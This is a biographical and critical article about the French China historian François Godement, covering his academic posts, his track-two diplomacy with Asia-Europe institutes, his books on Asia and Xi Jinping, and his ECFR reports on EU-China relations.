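# François Godement: the career and work of a French historian of China

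## Training, teaching and the Asia research centres he founded

François Godement, born in 1949, is a French historian of modern China and one of the main European writers on relations with Beijing. He is Special Advisor and Resident Senior Fellow for Asia and America at Institut Montaigne, a privately funded public policy think tank in Paris, according to its staff profile, *François Godement*. Until December 2018 he directed the Asia and China programme of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank with offices in several European capitals. He also taught in Paris for about three decades and founded two research centres on Asia there.

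### Education and university posts

Godement majored in history at the École normale supérieure on the rue d'Ulm, a selective Paris school that trains scholars and teachers, and did postgraduate study at Harvard University. He earned his doctorate in contemporary Chinese history at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school, according to *François Godement*, a profile by the Carnegie Endowment, the Washington think tank where he was once a fellow. Carnegie also lists Mandarin among his languages, which matters for his later work because much of it draws on what Chinese officials and scholars write for one another.

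He taught mainly at two Paris institutions, Inalco and Sciences Po. Inalco, the National Institute of Oriental Languages and Civilisations, teaches the languages and societies of Asia and other regions outside Western Europe. Sciences Po is a university for politics and public affairs, where he held a chair in political science. *François Godement* (2023), a profile by the China news service China.Table, also lists the University of California among the places he taught, without a date.

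The dates of the Paris posts are less certain. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, gives 1985 to 2014 for his professorships at Sciences Po and Inalco and also for the centre he created at a foreign policy institute, which he left in 2005, so those dates cannot be right for all three. According to other accounts, he was a professor of political science from 1992 and was at Inalco until 2006. Most likely, he began his institute work, and perhaps his teaching, in 1985 and left Sciences Po in 2014. An older profile, Institut Delors' *Francois Godement*, is consistent with that order, since it describes him as still teaching at Sciences Po after he had left Inalco.

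That older profile also lists him as director for strategy of Asia Centre, the second of his research centres. Some reference works still wrongly list both posts as current. ChinaFile's entry, though marked as updated in April 2025, still lists him as running ECFR's Asia and China programme, more than six years after he left.

### Centre Asie and the unofficial talks

Godement worked from 1985 to 2005 at the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), a foreign policy think tank in Paris, where he created its Asia centre, Centre Asie Ifri. Ifri's researchers write for officials, companies and journalists and bring them together with foreign specialists. The best-documented part of his time there is a series of meetings in the 1990s between European and Asian institutes.

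Diplomats call such meetings "track two" to distinguish them from the official first track. Research institutes invite scholars and serving officials. The officials usually attend in a private capacity, so nothing they say commits their government. They can suggest an idea, hear how the other side would receive it and drop it without diplomatic consequences. If the idea still seems sound, the institutes can write it into a paper and pass it to ministries before the next formal meeting. The practice is older than the Asian forums of the 1990s. In a history of relations between Japan and Europe, the Japan Center for International Exchange (JCIE) describes how David Rockefeller and three American policy scholars began discussing in 1972 how to bring Japan into Western policy dialogues, before any government initiative.

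Ifri had used the format before Godement began his own ventures. A 1994 programme from Ifri and the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) sets out a June meeting in Tokyo with sessions on security in Eastern Europe and on a possible "security architecture" for the Asia-Pacific. French, Italian and Japanese scholars gave papers. The French embassy hosted lunch, which suggests how close governments stay to talks that are formally unofficial.

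In 1995 Godement helped to set up a European committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific (CSCAP), a network of institutes that hold unofficial security talks. CSCAP had national committees in countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines, with a steering committee above them. The European committee let specialists from Europe join discussions about a region where their governments had little military power. Godement co-chaired it until 2008, at first with Gerald Segal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. In July 1996 the two wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* about a European security role in support of East Asian stability. An EU committee later replaced the European committee.

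His other venture of this kind was the Council for Asia-Europe Cooperation (CAEC). The first Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM), a summit of heads of state and government, took place in Bangkok in March 1996. The Japanese government proposed there that research institutes in the two regions set up their own forum, according to JCIE's *Council for Asia-Europe Cooperation (CAEC)*. Twelve institutes did so in June, six from Europe and six from Asia and Australia. Godement represented Ifri on the executive committee.

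The people involved already knew one another. Days before the Bangkok summit, Godement, Segal, the German scholar Hanns Maull and Simon Nuttall, a retired European Commission official, had published a joint newspaper article on the Europe-Asia agenda. Godement, Segal and Maull then joined the council's executive committee, and Nuttall helped run one of its first two task forces. His group wrote about why the two regions should cooperate and on what, while the other compiled an inventory of research on Asia-Europe relations. Both were to report to meetings in Paris, London and Tokyo before leaders met again in London in 1998.

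### The Paris meeting of November 1996

Godement directed the project behind the first of those meetings, which Ifri hosted on 5 and 6 November 1996 with support from the French foreign ministry's Policy Planning Staff and the Japanese foreign ministry. The proceedings, *Europe-Asie*, by de Charette, Nuttall and colleagues, record in unusual detail who came and what they discussed. The 75 participants, from 18 countries, included the head of the Policy Planning Staff, the director of the French foreign ministry's Asia department, and diplomats from Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and Vietnam. Scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also attended, as did executives from Renault and the arms maker Matra Défense, journalists from *Le Monde* and *Les Echos*, and Jacques Delors, the former president of the European Commission.

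In the published summary, the United States, Europe and Asia form a triangle with one weak side. Strong institutions tied the United States to both Europe and Asia, while Europe and Asia had growing trade with each other but almost no political structure to go with it. According to the summary, strengthening that side would give both regions more room in dealing with Washington. Europeans could look for Asian support against American trade measures such as the Helms-Burton law, which penalised foreign firms doing business in Cuba. Asian governments could bargain for a more certain American security commitment in return for fewer economic concessions. But the summary describes the American presence as indispensable to the security of both regions, and a security alliance between Europe and Asia as an illusion.

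The summary also acknowledges Europe's weakness in Asia. Europeans had acted there as trading states at best, and the EU countries had no common Asia policy beyond a recent, minimal agreement that the region mattered. The participants also saw that if the two regions negotiated as blocs, a quarrel inside either one could stop everything, while if some forty countries took part separately, their initiatives would scatter. The summary suggests that a smaller group of the most interested states might set priorities and start the process. Disagreements also belonged on the agenda, including those over forms of government, labour standards and limits on foreign investment.

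Hervé de Charette, the foreign minister who received the participants, explained in his foreword why a government would want such a conference. He wrote that informal participants are often forerunners who enable governments to align their positions on the most delicate subjects and work out joint projects, and he called their contribution a "decision-making aid". His ministry had backed the event, so his view was not neutral, but it shows what the ministry hoped to gain from its support.

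The council's influence on ASEM is difficult to judge. It continued its work until 2004. One of its task forces studied how the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 had affected relations between the regions. According to Ifri's *Asia-Europe Cooperation*, it concluded that Europeans looked forward to a regional grouping in Asia built around economic growth. Three more task forces prepared studies for the ASEM summit in Hanoi in October 2004. JCIE credits the council with helping to shape the ASEM agenda, but JCIE was also the council's Asian secretariat and so is not an independent judge. Officials and scholars also discussed the agenda together for years, which makes the council's own contribution hard to isolate. It is safer to say that the council gave Godement and a small circle of specialists regular access to the officials who prepared the summits.

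### A study for the defence ministry

Two of the officials at the Paris meeting came from the *Délégation aux affaires stratégiques* (DAS), the strategic affairs delegation of the French defence ministry. One headed its Asian bureau and the other was deputy director for regional questions. On 29 May 1997, less than seven months later, the DAS signed an agreement with Ifri for a study of European policies towards Asia, which Godement wrote.

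The result was Godement's *Les politiques européennes à l'égard de l'Asie* (1997), a "final report" of about 70 leaves that Ifri issued and the defence ministry's library still holds. It covers nuclear questions, the impact of the Asian economic crisis and diplomatic cooperation between Europe and Asia. The crisis began when Thailand let its currency fall on 2 July 1997, five weeks after the agreement, and then spread across the region. The ministry can hardly have ordered a chapter on it in May, so Godement probably widened the study as events unfolded.

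Under a research agreement, a ministry chooses a subject, an institute supplies a specialist, and the report goes first to the officials who asked for it, whereas a conference like the one in Paris serves everyone who attends. The ministry gets expertise without having to keep it on its own staff, and the institute gets income and a reader inside government. The risk is that researchers adopt the client's questions as their own. Whether that happened in 1997 cannot be determined from a library record, though Godement was already working on European policy towards Asia for CAEC.

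### Asia Centre and the Policy Planning Staff

Godement left Ifri in 2005 and founded Asia Centre that August with a team of researchers on contemporary Asia. It has sometimes been confused with the similarly named Centre Asie, a department of Ifri, but it was an independent institute. Asia Centre held discussions and published on Asia's international relations and on political and social change in the region. Godement was its president until 2009 and then its director for strategy.

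Asia Centre and ECFR jointly published *China Analysis*, a quarterly survey of Chinese news and debate that Godement edited. It served Europeans who had to follow Chinese arguments but could not read Chinese.

Both centres have outlived his involvement. Ifri's, now called the Center for Asian Studies, works mainly on China, Japan, India, Taiwan and the Indo-Pacific, and runs closed-door roundtables, expert seminars and an annual conference (Ifri, *Center for Asian Studies*). Ifri relies largely on private donors and in 2026 has more than 90 companies and organisations as partners. Its current funding is little guide to who paid for Centre Asie before 2005, when at least some project money came from the French state.

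Asia Centre is smaller and has turned to European research grants. It leads the work on China's regional and global strategies in "Dealing with a Resurgent China", a consortium funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. In *The Geopolitics of Tech & Trust, China’s Dilemma, Europe’s Moment*, a policy brief from that project, Asia Centre's vice-president Monnier argues that Chinese firms have lost the trust of foreign users because Beijing habitually mixes technology with ideology.

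Through much of this period Godement was also an external consultant to the foreign ministry's Policy Planning Staff, which had supported the 1996 conference. The unit plans further ahead than the departments that handle daily diplomacy, and it draws on outside specialists. It is unclear when the consultancy began, but Institut Delors' older profile mentions it alongside the Sciences Po chair. If he gave up that chair in 2014, as ChinaFile's dates suggest, he advised the ministry for at least ten years.

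His consultancy for the ministry ended in the summer of 2024, according to Institut Montaigne. MERICS's *François Godement*, a profile by a Berlin institute for research on China, still lists him in that role and at Carnegie. Carnegie confirms that he has left, which is a good reason to trust Institut Montaigne's account of the consultancy too. It is hard to establish what he told the ministry, because advice of this kind seldom becomes public, but his views are far easier to follow in his books.

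## His books on Asia and China, 1993 to 2021

Godement's books first covered East Asia as a whole and later China alone. Most of them deal in some way with how much strong states contributed to Asian growth and how growth changed those states.

### A history of the Asian boom

In *La Renaissance de l'Asie* (1993), a history of the modern Far East, Godement tries to explain why the region's economies were growing so fast. He also considers what the state contributed, whether democracy had a future there, and whether Asians shared an identity that might one day lead to unification. His Paris publisher, Odile Jacob, presented the book as one of the first major histories of the contemporary Far East.

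In 1993, scholars and politicians were arguing about why parts of Asia had grown rich. Some economists held that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had done so by opening themselves to markets, while others credited officials who steered cheap loans to chosen industries. Politicians such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore credited "Asian values", meaning respect for family, order and authority. If they were right, Asian countries could become rich without becoming democratic.

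Godement approached these disputes as a historian and took his account back to colonial rule. The enlarged edition, *La renaissance de l'Asie* (1995), has 425 pages, including about twenty of bibliography, which suggests that it synthesizes other scholars' research more than it presents new archival work. A history on this scale can show how colonialism, war and revolution formed the states that later managed the boom. It is less useful for isolating the causes of the boom, because the countries that grew quickly differed in too many other ways.

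Routledge published an English translation, *The New Asian Renaissance*, in 1997. Gerald Fry reviewed it in the *Journal of Asian Studies* the next year, by which time the Asian financial crisis had made the title awkward.

### The crisis of 1997 and 1998

After Thailand's devaluation, foreign lenders pulled out of much of East Asia, companies that had borrowed in dollars could not repay, and Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea fell into deep recession. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent to all three on condition that they raised interest rates, cut spending and closed weak banks.

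Godement now had to explain why the economies he had written about were failing, first in *Dragon de feu, dragon de papier* (1998), whose subtitle translates as "Does Asia have a future?", and then in *The Downsizing of Asia* (1999). The second book covers the region's economies from 1993, the year his first history appeared. He looks for causes in demography, crony capitalism, the large industrial groups and the decline of political authority, as well as in finance. He does not think the Asian miracle is over, but he argues that recovery depends on better discipline in the financial sector. Only about a third of the book is about the crash and the rescue, and much of the rest is about Asian values, identity and politics.

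The fullest assessment is by Nick J. Freeman (1999), in a review of *The Downsizing of Asia* for the *ASEAN Economic Bulletin*. Freeman most enjoyed the opening chapters, where Godement rejects the then-current theories of the crisis one by one. Godement argued that Asia had suffered a single regional crisis, not a series of national ones, and therefore needed a regional solution. He criticized the IMF harshly, saying it had tried to put out the fire with gasoline. He also thought Asian leaders faced a "Faustian deal". Those who followed the IMF's prescriptions would win praise abroad and then lose the next election amid social unrest and xenophobia, yet no government could hope to get through the crisis alone.

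Later events supported part of this. In Thailand, Chuan Leekpai's government carried out the IMF programme and lost heavily in January 2001 to Thaksin Shinawatra, who had campaigned as a nationalist. But South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, also accepted the IMF's terms, and his party kept the presidency in 2002. Malaysia took no IMF loan, imposed capital controls in September 1998 and recovered too, which counts against the claim that no country could manage alone.

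Godement ended the book with two scenarios. If policy did not change, a second Asian crisis would follow and cause a global crash. The better outcome required a worldwide effort to restore credit in Asia, an end to Japan's recession and a new "International Resolution Trust", presumably a body to deal with bad debts. Neither scenario came about. Most of the region was growing again by 1999, although Japan remained weak and governments never created the trust. The pessimistic forecast was not fully tested, because it assumed unchanged policy and the IMF had already loosened some of its conditions in 1998.

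Godement had argued that Asia's fate depended on Indonesia, China and Japan. Freeman, who was worried about share prices, wanted to add Wall Street. When a global crash came in 2008, it began in American mortgage lending instead, but Freeman was right that some of the danger lay outside Asia. Freeman also complained that Godement, like most writers on the Asian crisis, had little to say about the international banks and investors whose trading started it. This is a serious gap, because it is hard to work out what would bring lenders back without knowing why they fled.

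Freeman's other objections were milder. He found the second half of the book less coherent than the first and caught a few slips, such as calling James Wolfensohn, the World Bank's president, "Tom". He blamed hurried editing. Frank Ching also reviewed the book in *The China Quarterly* (2000), as did Stephen Green in *Millennium*, a journal of international relations.

The word "downsizing" fit events in China least of all. According to the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer (2025), a French learned society, China's economy overtook those of France in 2005, Britain in 2006, Germany in 2007 and Japan in 2010, and the crisis of 2008 sped up its rise. Godement correctly named China as one of the three countries that would decide Asia's future, but the book's title gave little hint of how China would do so.

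Godement grew more sceptical about the idea of a common Asia. In *Is an Asian Peace Possible Without a Régional Framework?*, an article for *Politique étrangère*, he listed the region's slow conversion to formal economic agreements as one of three forces for peace, but he doubted that the three would outweigh the Taiwan Strait dispute and the nuclear rivalry between India, Pakistan and China. He went further in *The Impossible Asian Union*, an interview with Thomann (2011), arguing that heavy militarisation and competing versions of history were undermining the integration under way.

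### From Asia to China

Godement had been writing about Asian communism since the start of the 1990s. With Jean-Luc Domenach, another French specialist on China, he edited *Communismes d'Asie*. In its subtitle, they asked whether communism there was dead or had changed form. The University of Zurich's bibliography, *Godement, François*, dates the book to 1993, while some lists give 1994. By *The Downsizing of Asia*, he had concluded that communism had changed form, writing that Chinese communism was converging with state capitalism.

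Godement used older history to explain what kind of state was emerging in China. *100 ans de Chine*, an article from 2000, compares China in that year with China in 1900. The Boxers, a peasant movement, attacked foreigners and Chinese Christians in 1900, and foreign armies put them down. A century later, China was applying to join the World Trade Organization and borrowing economic and legal reforms from the West. Godement argued that the country still showed the influence of the Empress Cixi, who ruled at the time of the Boxers. Nationalism remained strong, and both the elite and the population wanted modernity but feared dependence on others.

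The comparison helps explain why a government might open its markets and take a harsher tone at the same time, but it does not show how the fear passed from one century to the next. Schools, propaganda or recent quarrels could have created it anew. The following year he published *Chine – États-Unis*, on mistrust and pragmatism in relations between Beijing and Washington.

In *La Chine en 2025* (2008), a foresight paper for the French foreign ministry, Godement argued that China raised a more troubling prospect than any previous "Asian miracle", because it might combine great economic weight with a collective Leninist leadership, a small group at the top of a disciplined ruling party. Japan had seemed about to become the world's leading economy, but its political system was "arthritic". Singapore had a dominant party but only four million people. India was a democracy, and nobody expected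 its government and its companies to act as one. He left open whether China would combine the two. Its leadership remained Leninist, but Xi Jinping made it much less collective.

### *Que veut la Chine ?* and its English version

Godement published *Que veut la Chine ?* ("What does China want?") on 18 October 2012, three weeks before the congress at which Xi took over the Communist Party. The publisher's English title is *Whither China?*. The book's central idea is a "trap of transition". China had grown at an unprecedented rate over 33 years of reform, and the 2008 crisis had barely affected it. According to the book's summary, this success allowed the leaders to separate politics from economic decisions and disregard every serious political question. Social tensions rose and the leadership became more isolated. Godement left open whether China could manage a political transition, or even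 wanted to.

He starts with Chongqing, a vast city in the south-west where the Party secretary, Bo Xilai, combined a popular social programme with choirs singing "red songs" from the revolutionary past. Its rival was Guangdong, the export province on the south coast. Godement had followed the contest in *China Analysis*, the quarterly he edited. *One or two Chinese models* (2011), written by its contributors, noted that Xi and the security chief Zhou Yongkang had both pointedly praised Chongqing, while President Hu Jintao and his deputy premier Li Keqiang seemed to favour Guangdong. Seven of the nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, were about to be replaced, and the argument about how to run the economy had become a way of competing for their seats.

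Godement gives two chapters to elections. One is about Wukan, a village in Guangdong where residents drove out local officials over land sales in 2011 and then elected their own committee. The case seemed hopeful at first, but in 2016 a court jailed the elected village chief for bribery, and police suppressed the protests that had followed his arrest.

Foreign policy takes up much of the book's second half. Godement argues that Beijing became more assertive abroad after 2009 because of political competition at home. His main example is China's relationship with Japan, which had swung widely since 1978. A shift towards anti-Japanese "patriotic" education helped to turn a business relationship into a hostile one, in which a leader with rivals at home gains little by being conciliatory.

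The English edition, *Contemporary China* (2016), is Rhoda B. Miller's translation of this book, with a new ending. The eleven chapters listed run from Chongqing to the debate on foreign strategy. Godement could not have written the conclusion, "Xi Jinping Resets China", in October 2012, before Xi had taken office. In *The End of Chinese Ambiguity*, the Polish political scientist Michał Lubina (2017) estimated that more than 90% of the material deals with China before Xi. He based this estimate on the English text alone, as he had not read the French edition.

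Lubina admired much of it. He singled out details that only a specialist would know, such as Godement's demonstration that Chen Yun, not Deng Xiaoping, first used the phrase about crossing the river by feeling for the stones, the usual image for reform without a blueprint. He also thought the account of China's "strategic dualism" in foreign relations was brilliant. Godement describes China as having "one foot in the international system and one foot outside".

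Lubina also accused Godement of judging China from a Western liberal's viewpoint, with too much attention to civil society and elections and a belief that history moves towards democracy. He added that Beijing rejects the international order because it is Western, not because it is democratic. The criticism is fair where Godement scolds China for not adopting that order. It is less convincing about what Godement expected, since he called one chapter "Crossing the River, or the Impossible Political Transition". His two chapters on elections are also not obviously a Western imposition, since Chinese villagers had fought for an election.

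Lubina's other objection was that Xi had made the book out of date. Godement had seen the change coming well before the translation appeared. In an interview with Moulier-Boutang and Sélim (2013), *Entretien avec François Godement (Asia Centre)*, he told them that the questions their contributors were raising had been closed since the end of 2012. He thought the Party had the economy under control, but that this had brought heavier censorship and stifled social movements. The chapters are best read as an account of China in 2012, when its leaders still seemed to have choices.

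Xi's rule also casts doubt on the book's explanation of foreign policy. If rivalry among leaders had made Beijing assertive, its conduct should have softened once Xi had removed his rivals, but it hardened. Godement later gave a different reason in *Xi Jinping, the Innovative Restorer* (2019), where he predicted that as growth faltered Xi would need all the resources of nationalism to justify a rigid and intrusive regime. On that view, nationalism can make up for lost prosperity whether or not the leader has rivals.

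The French book had a political audience as well as an academic one. Five weeks after it came out, Godement and Domenach appeared before a committee of the Assemblée nationale for its *Table ronde sur la Chine* (2012). The committee had already heard them both in February 2011. Frédéric Puppatti reviewed the original in *China Perspectives* in 2013, and Ekta Singh (2017) reviewed the translation in *China Report*.

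### Reading Xi Jinping's words

After *La Chine à nos portes* (2018), a book on European policy written with Abigaël Vasselier, Godement turned to Xi Jinping's language in *Les mots de Xi Jinping* ("The words of Xi Jinping", 2021). Two earlier essays he wrote for Institut Montaigne show how he uses such language as evidence. He picks a word or phrase that Xi favours, traces who used it before, and asks what he can learn from the borrowing about how Xi means to rule. He then compares his interpretation with what Xi has done.

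In the 2019 essay, Godement counts the word "struggle" 56 times in a single speech. He adds that "great struggle", a phrase from Mao's Cultural Revolution, had been back in use since 2012. Another revived term, the "two-faced" individual, was common in Soviet politics in the 1920s and 1930s. He concludes from this language and from Xi's purges that Xi wants to restore the Party as a disciplined Leninist machine.

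This kind of reading makes sense for China because the Party words its set phrases carefully and expects officials to repeat them, so a change of wording can be an instruction. Counting words is the weaker part of the method, because Godement doesn't compare the 56 uses of "struggle" with counts from Xi's earlier speeches or his predecessor's.

Godement compares Xi with Liu Shaoqi, the deputy Mao purged in the Cultural Revolution, and thinks this fits better than the comparison with Mao that many commentators make. In Godement's view, Xi wants order, as Liu did, while Mao enjoyed chaos and used crowds against his opponents. Xi relies on anti-corruption campaigns, rules and digital surveillance, and never allows a movement to grow from below. This is the most useful argument in the two essays because it explains how a leader can praise Mao and still dread anything like his mass campaigns.

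In *Portrait of Xi Jinping* (2018), Godement works from an interview that Xi gave to an official magazine in 2000. Xi spoke of hardships that "temper like steel", which reminds Godement of Stalin. The echo is real, but Xi, who had spent years in a poor village, may have taken the image from *How the Steel Was Tempered*, a Soviet novel about a young revolutionary that was standard reading for his generation in China.

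In the same essay, Godement draws his boldest historical parallel, calling Xi's rule a second Restoration. The first, which historians call the Tongzhi Restoration, began in the 1860s after the Taiping and Muslim rebellions. The Qing dynasty built arsenals, adopted Western knowledge selectively and set up companies under private management and public supervision. Godement finds a similar mix of markets and a firm state under Xi, who had seen it work in Zhejiang, the province he ran in the 2000s. Small family businesses and heavy public investment there produced growth of up to 15% a year. However, Godement stretches the first Restoration over half a century, while historians usually end it with the Tongzhi emperor's death in 1875.

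He also compares Xi with Soviet leaders, and the comparisons do not all agree. Lubina praises a passage in *Contemporary China* that presents Xi as a Chinese Andropov, the former KGB chief who tried to restore discipline in the early 1980s. In the essays, Godement describes Xi as an upside-down Gorbachev, who rose through the system as an unknown and then tightened it, but also as wearing Brezhnev's long coat. Each comparison captures something about Xi, but together they would fit almost any outcome, so they are of little help in forecasting.

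In the 2018 portrait, Godement also mistakenly places Xi's doctorate before his job as secretary to General Geng Biao. Xi took the job in 1979 and received the degree in 2002. The mistake matters a little because Godement uses the order of events to explain how Xi's outlook formed, but his argument about Liu Shaoqi does not depend on it.

Godement has kept up this kind of reading since the book. The October 2022 issue of *China Trends*, an Institut Montaigne series, is on figures of speech in Chinese foreign policy.

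## European China policy at ECFR, and the Carnegie fellowship

Godement had written about European policy towards Asia since the 1990s, alongside his histories of the region. At ECFR, which opened in October 2007, European policy became his main subject, and most of his work on it dealt with China.

Godement was probably working with ECFR by the first half of 2008, since the earliest interviews cited in his first major ECFR report date from that May. He was a senior policy fellow when the report came out in April 2009, and may have joined the project through Asia Centre, ECFR's partner in the research. He most likely took over the Asia and China programme between July 2011 and about 2015, and he ran it until December 2018. His biography in an ECFR brief of July 2011 does not call him a director. An undated biography from the Asan Plenum, a conference in Seoul, does, and the newest works it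 lists are from 2015.

ECFR's list of the programme's output includes long reports, commentaries, podcasts and morning debates in Paris. The subjects included North Korea, Chinese state-owned companies and China's view of the global order. Three reports on Europe's position, from 2009, 2011 and 2017, best show how Godement's thinking developed.

### The 2009 power audit

Godement wrote the first report, *A Power Audit of EU-China Relations*, with John Fox, a former British diplomat in Beijing. They set out to explain why the EU got so little from China despite the size of its market. A specialist on each of the 27 member states surveyed that country's relations with China, and Godement and Fox interviewed officials and experts in Beijing and four European capitals.

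They then scored each government on eight main items. The political items included its position on Taiwan, its willingness to meet the Dalai Lama and the prominence it gave to human rights. The economic items included its attitude to Chinese investment and its votes on anti-dumping duties, which the EU charges on imports sold at unfairly low prices. They plotted politics on one axis and economics on the other, which sorted the governments into four groups.

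| Group | Members in 2009 | On politics | On trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive Industrialists | Czech Republic, Germany, Poland | Ready to criticise China | Ready to restrict imports |
| Ideological Free-Traders | Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | Mostly ready to criticise China | Opposed to restrictions |
| Accommodating Mercantilists | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain | Avoided confrontation | Favoured anti-dumping duties |
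| European Followers | Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg | Deferred to the EU | Deferred to the EU |

France had been clearly mercantilist under Jacques Chirac, but it no longer fit any group because Nicolas Sarkozy swung between courting Beijing and criticising it over Tibet. Germany had changed groups when Angela Merkel replaced Gerhard Schröder in 2005. The groups therefore describe governments at one moment more than lasting national interests. Fox and Godement list the items they scored but give no weights, so readers cannot recalculate where a country belongs.

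Fox and Godement called the EU's policy "unconditional engagement". European officials assumed that contact with Europe would gradually make China's economy freer and its politics more democratic, so they gave China the benefits of cooperation and asked for little in return. The EU's trade deficit with China had reached €169 billion. Fox and Godement acknowledged that the deficit had not yet unbalanced the European economy as a whole, but they blamed part of it on the obstacles European companies faced in China. They also thought Beijing had treated joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 as the end of reform, whereas Europeans had expected more reform to follow.

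In their account, China used the EU's weaknesses to its advantage. It sold freely into an open market while protecting its own, turned European complaints into formal dialogues that achieved nothing, and played member states off against one another. Their clearest example is the arms embargo that Europe imposed after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. By late 2004 most member states supported lifting it. Then the United States objected, and in March 2005 China passed a law that restated its case for using force against Taiwan. Support weakened in Britain and elsewhere while France kept pushing to lift the embargo, and after months of public argument the EU postponed the decision.

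Fox and Godement proposed "reciprocal engagement", in which the EU would concentrate on a few subjects where joint pressure might work and ask for something specific in exchange for each concession. It might lift the arms embargo, for example, if China backed stronger sanctions on Iran. It might also grant China market economy status, which would make anti-dumping duties harder to impose, if China removed particular barriers to trade and investment. The second offer was weaker than it looked because, as they noted, the EU's right to use its stricter anti-dumping method would expire by 2016 anyway, so China could wait.

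The most surprising proposal, given Godement's later work, was to make Chinese investment in Europe easier. Fox and Godement suggested welcoming it in transport, energy distribution and telecoms if China opened its own infrastructure projects to foreign firms. They wanted to exclude defence and to protect technology by giving the EU part-ownership of patents it had helped fund.

ECFR promoted the audit to governments and the press. Barber (2009) discussed it in a *Financial Times* feature that April. The guests at a closed launch, listed in ECFR's *Launch of Power Audit of EU-China Relations*, included Bulgarian foreign ministry officials, members of parliament and television journalists. A year later, ECFR's *A Global China Policy*, also by Godement, claimed that events had vindicated the audit, citing China's conduct over Iran and at the Copenhagen climate conference. Those events support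 the audit's description of China, but they did not test the policy it proposed, because the EU had not tried it.

### The Scramble for Europe

In *The Scramble for Europe*, Godement, Parello-Plesner and Richard (2011) argued that the euro crisis had weakened the EU's bargaining position with China because indebted governments were competing for Chinese money. They examined government bonds, company takeovers and public contracts.

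They found that China's bond purchases brought more publicity than money. In July 2010 China announced that it would buy €1 billion of Spanish debt. The news restored confidence in the market, but China probably bought only about €400 million. An official at the European Central Bank put Chinese lending to the southern countries at €15 billion to €20 billion, and called it "peanuts". Nobody could check the amounts, because China kept the composition of its reserves secret and Europe did not collect the figures centrally.

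Takeovers were growing faster. In the first half of 2011, three acquisitions each exceeded $1.3 billion, which had been China's total direct investment in Europe five years earlier. Chinese firms and banks committed $64 billion between October 2010 and March 2011, more than half of all commitments recorded since early 2008. Godement and his co-authors warned that this total was probably too high because it included soft loans and deals that companies had signed but not carried out.

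Their main example of a public contract was part of Poland's A2 motorway. The Chinese state company COVEC won it with a bid of less than half the budget, brought in Chinese workers and abandoned the unfinished road in June 2011. European companies had little chance of similar work in China, where the government kept most public contracts closed to them.

They also revised the 2009 grouping of European countries, arguing that the four groups had largely given way to two: the "frustrated market-openers", such as Germany, France and Britain, and the "cash-strapped deal-seekers" of the south and east. Hungary was an example of how far a government could shift. Viktor Orbán met the Dalai Lama as prime minister in 2000, but in June 2011, back in office, he announced an alliance with China while his government tried to silence Tibetan groups.

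Godement kept writing about the subject for the rest of the year. That July he published the article *Europe for Sale* with Project Syndicate. After EU leaders decided in October to seek Chinese money for their rescue fund, he asked in *Saving the euro* whether Europe needed the money and how much independence it would lose by taking it.

### China at the Gates

By 2017 the worst of the crisis was over, but Chinese companies were buying more than ever. In *China at the Gates*, Godement and Vasselier cite an estimate of €35 billion in completed Chinese investments in the EU in 2016, up 77% in a year. European investment in China had fallen to €7.7 billion.

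Godement and Vasselier examined 336 Chinese acquisitions in the EU from 2005 to 2017 and linked 117 of them directly to the targets of Manufacturing 2025, Beijing's plan to lead in industries such as robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles. Of those 117, 63 took place from 2014 onwards. The other 54 came before the plan existed, so a purchase could match its targets without the plan having caused it. Godement and Vasselier accept that the policy was not entirely new. They quote an observer in France who had no proof of a grand plan but thought it looked very much like one.

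Their individual cases are more persuasive. In 2013 a company owned by the city of Yantai bought Manoir Industries, a French maker of parts for the nuclear industry. It then acquired other specialist suppliers and came close to a monopoly on critical parts for nuclear waste treatment plants. In Spain, a Chinese aerospace group bought Aritex, which makes assembly lines for aircraft, and said the purchase would help it expand into the military sector. Merger rules could not stop such deals, because they protect competition and the buyers were often new to the market.

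The report also shows that China accounted for only 309 of the 5,845 foreign investment projects recorded in Europe in 2016. Chinese state firms had taken over the port of Piraeus and were buying terminals in Belgium and Spain, but eastern Europe got mostly promises. China had offered its 16 partner countries there the same credit line of about $10 billion year after year. Serbia's railway loan carried 4.6% interest, with reductions if the equipment was Chinese, while EU members could borrow more cheaply on the open market. The report gives inconsistent figures for investment in the region. One chapter puts eastern Europe's share at under 3%, but another gives €2.8 billion, which would be 8% of the EU total.

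Godement and Vasselier found that Beijing's political influence involved fewer direct orders than they might have expected. After Greece blocked an EU statement on human rights in China at the United Nations in June 2017, a Chinese state newspaper said Beijing had never asked Greece to do so. Godement and Vasselier thought this plausible, since many European politicians and business people already knew what China wanted to hear. But China did apply pressure on matters it considered vital. After Ireland signed a statement criticising China's human rights record in 2016, Beijing threatened Irish beef exports, and it did not open its market to Irish beef until April 2017.

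Godement and Vasselier urged the EU to finish its investment screening system and to replace scattered national initiatives with common strategies. They also wanted European diplomats to work more closely with countries such as Japan, India and Australia, and to stop quarrels over investment from spoiling other parts of the relationship with China. The dispute over market economy status had this effect at the EU-China summit in June 2017, when China refused to issue a joint statement on climate change that negotiators had already prepared.

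*La Chine à nos portes* (2018), by the same two authors, covers the same subject. Its subtitle, "a strategy for Europe", suggests more advice than the word "audit" did. The publisher, Odile Jacob, presents the book as an update on China-EU relations and mentions no new fieldwork. The book probably mattered most for bringing the subject to a new audience, since a Paris trade publisher could reach French readers who don't read think-tank reports.

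### China Analysis

Godement's reports relied heavily on European interviews, while the programme used *China Analysis*, the quarterly he edited, to follow the Chinese side of the argument. Later issues covered Russia, artificial intelligence and Donald Trump's trade policy, on which contributors compared Chinese and Taiwanese views.

In the 2011 issue on the rival "models" of Chongqing and Guangdong, contributors set out the economic argument between the two, then treated leaders' praise for either place as a clue to their alliances, because senior officials in China rarely criticise one another in public.

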